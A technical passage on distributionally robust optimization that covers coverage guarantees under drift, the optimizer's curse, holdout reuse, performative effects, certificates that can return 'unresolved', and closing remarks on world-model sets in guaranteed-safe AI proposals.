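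Forcing average coverage close to its target also distorts the intervals when nothing drifts. A perfect forecaster with a 10 per cent chance of missing each outcome has about 100 misses in 1,000 periods, with a standard deviation of 9.5. An algorithm that must stay closer to 100 has to widen or narrow intervals that were already right. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that this distortion is negligible if the permitted deviation in the average shrinks no faster than 1/√T. With a constant γ, the permitted deviation shrinks like 1/T, and coverage in individual periods fluctuates indefinitely.

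### Changes without precedent

Keehan and colleagues' theorem assumes that the drift profile is known, which is rarely true in planning. They propose tuning it instead. The theory supplies a family of weightings, and the planner picks the radius and drift rate that gave the best decisions on past data. They argue that the assumption is therefore not restrictive in practice.

This is a reasonable answer for out-of-sample cost, and the newsvendor results support it, but it doesn't preserve the coverage guarantee. With one item and δ = 0.05, the drift bound that Keehan and colleagues derive for their demand process is 60 units per period, on a range of 0 to 1,000. Even with the best triangular weights, the one-dimensional formula then gives a radius of about 840 units, which excludes almost nothing. The tuned set did well because the planner chose among about 900 combinations of radius and drift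 rate by their cost on 30 past orders, which doesn't test coverage.

Tuning also can't detect a change that hasn't happened yet. Keehan and colleagues give an example in which every past outcome has the same value and the next period's distribution lies at distance θ from it. Every weighting produces the same centre, so the set misses the next distribution whenever its radius is below θ. The past data are identical whether θ is 0 or 500, and a newsvendor tuning on them would find that a radius of zero gave a perfect order in all 30 tuning periods.

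The other methods have the same limit. A Markov or autoregressive set assumes that the rule of change is constant, and a regime-switching set assumes that the next regime resembles an earlier one. Barber and colleagues call their bound meaningless when the drift is extremely large, and recommend their method where the planner has some prior knowledge of how the data change. Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change, but it responds only after misses have occurred.

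A planner who fears a particular change can write it down as a scenario, as in the expert example, and add its distance to the radius. If mean demand might jump by 200, that adds 200 to a Wasserstein radius regardless of the data, and the plan will usually turn out to be more cautious than necessary. Engineers can sometimes limit the change instead. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, design a controller that keeps the distribution of a system's true state within a Wasserstein set around its predicted one. That works for an aircraft or a robot, whose motion the controller can correct, but a newsvendor cannot correct demand this way.

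## Does the guarantee survive an optimizer that searches for the set's weak points?

The planner's search can invalidate a certificate even when the distribution doesn't drift. The decision with the lowest certificate tends to be one whose certificate is too low, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The bound still holds if the calibration covered every decision, but it may fail if the calibration covered only one.

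### One decision or all of them

Coverage gives the strongest protection, because if the set contains the true distribution P, its worst case bounds the cost of every decision at once. A set with 95 per cent coverage misses P for at most one sample in twenty, and the optimizer's search cannot raise that share.

A radius tuned at one fixed decision does not guarantee protection against an optimizer that searches for weak points. Suppose a planner has 200 decisions that all truly cost 10. Half have a steepness of 1 and half a steepness of 3. The errors in the sample means are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1 times the steepness. Each decision's certificate is its sample mean plus its steepness times ε, and it holds if it is at least 10. For one decision fixed in advance, ε = 0.164 gives 95 per cent reliability. But the lowest of the 200 certificates holds only if all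 of them do, which happens about once in 28,500 samples. Restoring 95 per cent reliability requires a radius of 0.347. Lam's simultaneous calibration makes this kind of correction for KL sets.

With the small radius, the optimizer also tends to pick steep decisions. Among 100 decisions, the luckiest has a sample mean about 2.5 standard deviations too low, an error of 0.25 per unit of steepness. With ε = 0.164, the penalty offsets only part of this error, and the rest grows in proportion to steepness. The lowest certificate averages 9.91 among the gentle decisions and 9.74 among the steep ones. With ε = 0.347, the averages are 10.10 and 10.29, so the optimizer usually picks a gentle decision.

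*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect in forecasting, where small prediction errors become large decision errors if the optimizer pushes along sensitive directions. It trains a radius that varies with current conditions, using an objective that combines prediction loss, calibration, radius size and the cost of past decisions. As with the end-to-end methods, this training doesn't guarantee coverage.

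Selection can also happen across problems. Sets with Guo's conformal radius contain the truth in 95 per cent of tasks on average. Across 20 independent tasks, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one set misses the truth, and an investor who acts only on the task with the lowest certificate may well pick one of the misses. Guo also describes an ideal radius that would reach the target separately for each value of a task's features. With that radius, the investor could safely select tasks by their features, but not by how favourable their samples were.

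### A certificate that always fails

Van Parys and colleagues showed that a likelihood-set certificate for a fixed decision fails with a probability that falls like exp(−rN). They left open whether this holds for the decision the optimizer picks. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that the bound holds for that decision too when outcomes take finitely many values. For continuous outcomes, they constructed a problem in which the certificate of the chosen decision fails with probability one, at every sample size and every radius below log 2.

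For example, suppose outcomes ξ are uniform between −1 and 1, a decision is a whole number k, and its cost is 1 + sin(kξ). The true expected cost is exactly 1 for every k. However, for almost any sample, some very large k puts the sine close to −1 at every observation, so the cost is close to 0 throughout the sample. (Liu and colleagues use a related fact, that sin 1, sin 2, sin 3, ... come arbitrarily close to every number between −1 and 1.) A likelihood set of radius r lets the opponent in the min-max problem put at most 1 − e^(−r) of the probability outside the sample, where the cost is at most 2. The certificate is therefore about 2(1 − e^(−r)), which is below 1 whenever r is below log 2. With r = 0.05, the planner reports a bound of about 0.10 for a decision whose true expected cost is 1.

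A Wasserstein set doesn't have this weakness. The cost of decision k rises from 0 to 2 over a distance of π/k, so when k is large, the opponent can raise the cost at every observation to 2 even with a tiny radius.

Liu and colleagues repair the likelihood set in a similar way. Their *smoothed* set first lets the sample move by a small Wasserstein distance ε and then allows a divergence of up to r from the moved sample. If outcomes lie in a closed and bounded region, the probability that any certificate fails again falls at rate r, however complicated the family of costs is.

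They state a finite-sample bound for a version that uses the *Lévy–Prokhorov distance* instead of the Wasserstein distance. A Lévy–Prokhorov set of size ε lets a share ε of the probability move any distance and the rest move by at most ε. The probability that any certificate fails is at most (8/ε)^M × exp(−rN), where M is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all possible outcomes. For outcomes between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, M is 20, and 1,000 observations give 95 per cent reliability with r = 0.091. For the ten-dimensional cube, M is at least 4 trillion, so the bound is useless at any realistic sample size. The bound requires no condition on the costs, but it weakens as the dimension of the outcomes grows.

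### Reusing a validation sample

A fresh validation sample gives an unbiased estimate of a decision's cost. Once the planner uses that estimate to adjust the radius, the next decision also depends on the sample, and after many rounds the planner may have fitted the radius to the sample's errors.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the effect on pure noise. The experiment used 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation in size in each. Combining the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations gave a classifier that was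 right on more than 63 per cent of the holdout points. The kept attributes had holdout correlations of only about 0.015 in size on average, but combining 500 of them was enough to produce the false accuracy.

Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, limits how much the analyst learns about the holdout set. If the training and holdout averages of a quantity roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training average. If they differ, it returns the holdout average with added noise and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. With a threshold of 0.04, this prevented the overfitting in the experiment, though the settings were looser than the proof requires. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten and a tolerance of 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence, the constants in the theorem require about 17 million holdout points.

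A counting argument from the same paper is more practical for choosing a radius. Suppose the planner checks ten radii in turn, receives only "pass" or "fail" each time, and uses the answers to choose the next radius. Across all possible sequences of answers, there are at most 1,023 different checks. If the margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, making all of them valid together takes a validation sample about 3.3 times as large as a single check needs. A planner who stops at the first pass has ten possible checks and needs about 1.8 times as much data as for a single check.

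### How far the true cost can exceed the certificate

Suppose the radius is ε but P lies at a distance of ε + δ from the empirical distribution. The mixture of the two with weight ε/(ε + δ) on P lies within ε of the empirical distribution, so it belongs to the set. It also lies within δ of P, so by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem the true cost exceeds the certificate by at most the steepness times δ.

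In the example of actions A and B, a radius of 0.4 gives certificates of 10.4 for A and 10.2 for B, so the planner chooses B. If the true distance is 0.7, δ is 0.3 and B can cost up to 10.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 11.1, while A can cost at most 10.7.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result for closed, convex ambiguity sets, including sets other than Wasserstein balls. It implies that the shortfall is at most the cost's steepness times the Wasserstein distance from P to the nearest distribution in the set, and that some cost reaches this limit. For example, in the ten-dimensional cube, a set containing only reweightings of the 1,000 observations leaves a shortfall of at least 0.179 for some cost with a steepness of 1, whatever the radius.

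The optimization itself produces a sharper diagnostic. For a Wasserstein set, the worst-case cost of a decision equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of [λε + average over observations of max over ξ of (h(x, ξ) − λ × distance from ξ to the observation)].

The *multiplier* λ is a penalty on each unit of distance that probability moves. At the minimum, it equals the rate at which the certificate rises with the radius. For convex costs and unbounded outcomes, λ equals the steepness. It can be smaller when outcomes are bounded, as in the earlier example, where the worst case rose by only two thirds of ε.

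The certificate is a concave function of the radius, so extending it in a straight line with slope λ never underestimates it at a larger radius. If P lies δ beyond the radius, the true cost is at most the certificate plus λδ. A planner can report both the certificate and the multiplier, which are 10.2 and 3 for B, and 10.4 and 1 for A. The two bounds cross at a radius of 0.5, only 0.1 above the radius used, so a planner who doesn't know the radius to within 0.1 has little reason to prefer B. The multiplier measures the consequences of an error in the radius but not the size of the error, δ.

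### Outcomes that nobody has seen

A hazard with a 1 per cent probability is absent from 100 observations 37 per cent of the time. Suppose the hazard is the disaster from the earlier example, which costs 1,000, and the planner can insure against it for 5. Insurance is worth buying, but after a sample without the disaster the planner will buy it only if the ambiguity set includes a distribution that gives the disaster a probability above 0.5 per cent.

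The table shows the highest probability that each set allows, if all 100 observations lie at the same distance from the hazard.

| Set around 100 observations | Hazard at distance 20 | Distance 50 | Distance 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q, P̂), any radius | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL(P̂, Q), radius 0.0192 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wasserstein type 1, radius 0.5 | 2.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Wasserstein type 2, radius 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
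| Lévy–Prokhorov, size 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With the first set, the planner never buys insurance. Liu and colleagues prove that no method whose certificate can't exceed the largest observed cost can guarantee that the failure probability falls exponentially for every possible distribution. A hazard of probability p is absent from N observations with probability (1 − p)^N, and p can be arbitrarily small.

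The likelihood set protects against the hazard only if the planner lists it as possible. The table gives this set Lam's one-degree radius, which is slightly too small for this purpose. A hazard with a probability just above 1.9 per cent is missing from 100 observations about 15 per cent of the time, and the certificate then fails. Lowering that chance to 5 per cent requires a radius of log(20)/N, or 0.030, which allows the hazard a probability of just under 3 per cent.

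In a type-1 Wasserstein set, covering a 1 per cent hazard at a distance of 500 takes a radius of 5, ten times the radius in the table. A larger radius also raises the certificates of decisions that the hazard doesn't affect. The planner must still know the hazard's cost, because no radius corrects a cost function that is wrong in a region without data.

### Noise, sampling error and fake records in one set

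Past records can be inaccurate as well as scarce. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) combines three kinds of error in one set. Every record may contain noise up to a stated limit, a share α of the records may be fake, and the clean sample may differ from P by a KL divergence of up to r. In the worst case, the opponent raises each recorded cost by as much as the noise limit allows, replaces the lowest-cost share α of the records with the most expensive possible outcome, and then chooses the worst distribution in a likelihood set around the result.

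Suppose ten records show costs of 1, 2 and so on up to 10, with a mean of 5.5. Noise may have lowered each recorded cost by up to 0.5, one record in ten may be fake, and no outcome can cost more than 100. Allowing for the worst case of both the noise and the fake record raises the mean to 15.85, and a radius of r = 0.05 then gives a certificate of about 27.1.

The dual form has one multiplier for α and one for r, so a planner can see which assumption matters most. Raising either r by 0.01 or the share of fake records by one percentage point adds about 1.3 to the certificate. Raising the noise limit by 0.1 adds only 0.08. This planner would gain more from checking records for fakes than from measuring costs more precisely.

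Bennouna and Van Parys prove that the probability that any decision's certificate fails is at most exp(−rT + a constant), where T is the number of records. The constant depends on the range of outcomes but not on the decisions, so the guarantee survives the optimizer's search. However, the planner must choose valid limits for the noise and the fake records without being able to tell from the records which are fake. In a portfolio study with real stock data, Bennouna and Van Parys selected the settings by validation and found a better trade-off between risk and return than with four other methods, which is evidence about out-of-sample performance but not about the guarantee.

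### When the plan changes the distribution

Decisions can also change the distribution. For example, when a bank announces a credit-scoring rule, applicants adjust their finances to fit it. Machine-learning researchers call this effect *performativity*.

The firm from the earlier example again builds capacity x at a cost of x²/2 and earns xξ, but capacity now lowers the margin, so that ξ has a mean of 1 − x/2. The firm's data come from a time when its capacity was 0.2 and the mean margin was 0.9. If sampling error is negligible and the firm treats the distribution as fixed, it builds 0.9 and expects a cost of −0.405. That capacity lowers the mean margin to 0.55, so the true expected cost is −0.09. The shortfall of 0.315 equals the steepness of the decision, 0.9, times the distance the distribution moved, 0.35.

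If the firm kept collecting new data and replanning, it would build 0.55, then 0.725, and eventually settle at two thirds. This is a *stable point*, the best decision for the distribution that it produces. The *performative optimum*, the decision with the lowest cost once its own effect counts, is a capacity of 0.5, with a cost of −0.25 compared with −0.22 at the stable point. If each unit of capacity lowered the margin by 1 or more, replanning would generally never settle.

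A radius that grows with the distance from the old decision can solve the problem in this example. The firm knows that the distribution moves by 0.5 for each unit of change in capacity, so it uses a radius of 0.5 × |x − 0.2|. For capacities above 0.2, the worst-case cost is x² − x, which is lowest at 0.5. The certificate of −0.25 is exact because the worst shift in the set is the one that capacity actually causes. If extra capacity raised the margin instead, the same radius would be too pessimistic.

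Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, let both the centre and the size of the set depend on the decision. They prove that repeated robust retraining converges to a stable point if the cost is smooth and strongly convex in the decision and certain other conditions hold. They also bound the distance from this point to the optimum. They test the method on a simulated credit-scoring problem.

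Their theory assumes a limit on how far the distribution moves per unit of change in the decision. A firm that has only ever tried one capacity can't estimate this limit from its own data. Their method also samples each round from the distribution that the latest decision produced, so the firm has no data on a decision until it has tried it. A planner can reduce the risk of an untried decision by changing the decision in small steps and measuring the response, but reaching a good decision then takes longer.

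### Certificates that can answer "unresolved"

The min-max rule always returns a decision, even when the data can't show which option is better. *Certifying Distributionally Robust Decisions from Projection Observations* (Ahadi and Paynabar, 2026) proposes a procedure that can decline to choose. In the experiments it studies, each trial reveals one number, a known weighted sum of hidden normal factors. The procedure looks for the decision with the lowest sum of mean and standard deviation, which is the worst-case cost over a moment set when the loss is linear.

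The procedure builds a confidence set for the unknown means and covariances. It returns a decision only if that decision beats every alternative under every model in the set. Otherwise, it returns "unresolved". If the set contains the true model at every planned checkpoint, the procedure can't return a wrong decision, however many candidates it compares and whichever checkpoint it stops at.

In one of their examples, the loss from decision 1 is the first factor plus 0.2 times the second, and the loss from decision 2 is the second factor plus 0.2 times the first. Trials measure each factor separately, so they can't be used to estimate the covariance. The first factor has mean 0 and variance 1, and the second has mean b and variance 0.04. If b is below 0.8, decision 2 is better for every possible covariance, and if b is above 1.2, decision 1 is. Between those values, the better decision depends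 on the covariance. At b = 0.9, decision 2 is better by 0.15 if the covariance is −0.18, and decision 1 is better by 0.07 if it is +0.18.

More trials of the same kind can't settle this case. Ahadi and Paynabar prove that any rule that errs at most 5 per cent of the time under both covariances must return "unresolved" at least 90 per cent of the time. A trial that measured the sum of the factors would reveal the covariance.

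In 1,900 simulated runs on problems that the trials could settle, the procedure always reached a decision and made no errors. The average number of observations rose from 1,500 when the margin between the options was 0.30 to about 402,000 when it was 0.01. The theory requires normally distributed outcomes and repeated trials, and it doesn't cover an ambiguity radius chosen from the data.

The same test can be applied to actions A and B. Their sample means differ by 1, and the difference between their costs can have a steepness of up to 3 + 1 = 4, so a planner can show that B is cheaper under every distribution in the set only if ε is below 0.25. The test cannot show that A is cheaper at any radius, because the set always contains the sample distribution, under which B costs less. Above a radius of 0.5, the min-max rule picks A because its worst case is lower, while the test returns "unresolved".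 The planner then needs more data or a default action.

### Sets of world models in guaranteed-safe AI

Some proposals for AI safety depend on a set of possible models in a similar way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and co-authors, proposes that an AI system should come with a proof of safety. The framework consists of a *world model* of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The proof holds only relative to the world model. If the planner uses a set of models to represent uncertainty, the proof becomes a worst-case certificate, and someone has to decide how large the set should be. The framework doesn't include a formula for that size.

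A planner could use a learned model's measured error as the radius, but only for the situations in which the error was measured. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis, and points to research in which agents learn such models with a measurable *abstraction error*, the error from replacing the environment with a simpler model. Suppose a model is accurate for every action except one, where its error is 1, and the current policy takes that action 1 per cent of the time. The average error is 0.01, but it becomes 100 times as large if an optimizer switches to always taking that action.

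In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. Errors in observation, memory, predicted dynamics or planning can lead to unsafe decisions, and these errors can persist when the system updates its model.

A planner can use Bayesian statistics to choose the set's size with a coverage guarantee. The planner lists possible models, gives each a prior probability, and keeps every model whose posterior probability is at least 5 per cent of its prior. Ville's inequality, which bounds the probability that a fair gamble ever multiplies a stake by a given factor, implies that the true model stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This guarantee holds whatever actions the system takes and whenever the planner checks, so an optimizer can search the set freely.

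However, the guarantee requires the true model to be on the list. If it is missing, the posterior can concentrate on the listed models that best fit past data. The set then shrinks and the certificate tightens as data accumulate, but the optimizer can still choose actions whose effects none of the listed models describe correctly.
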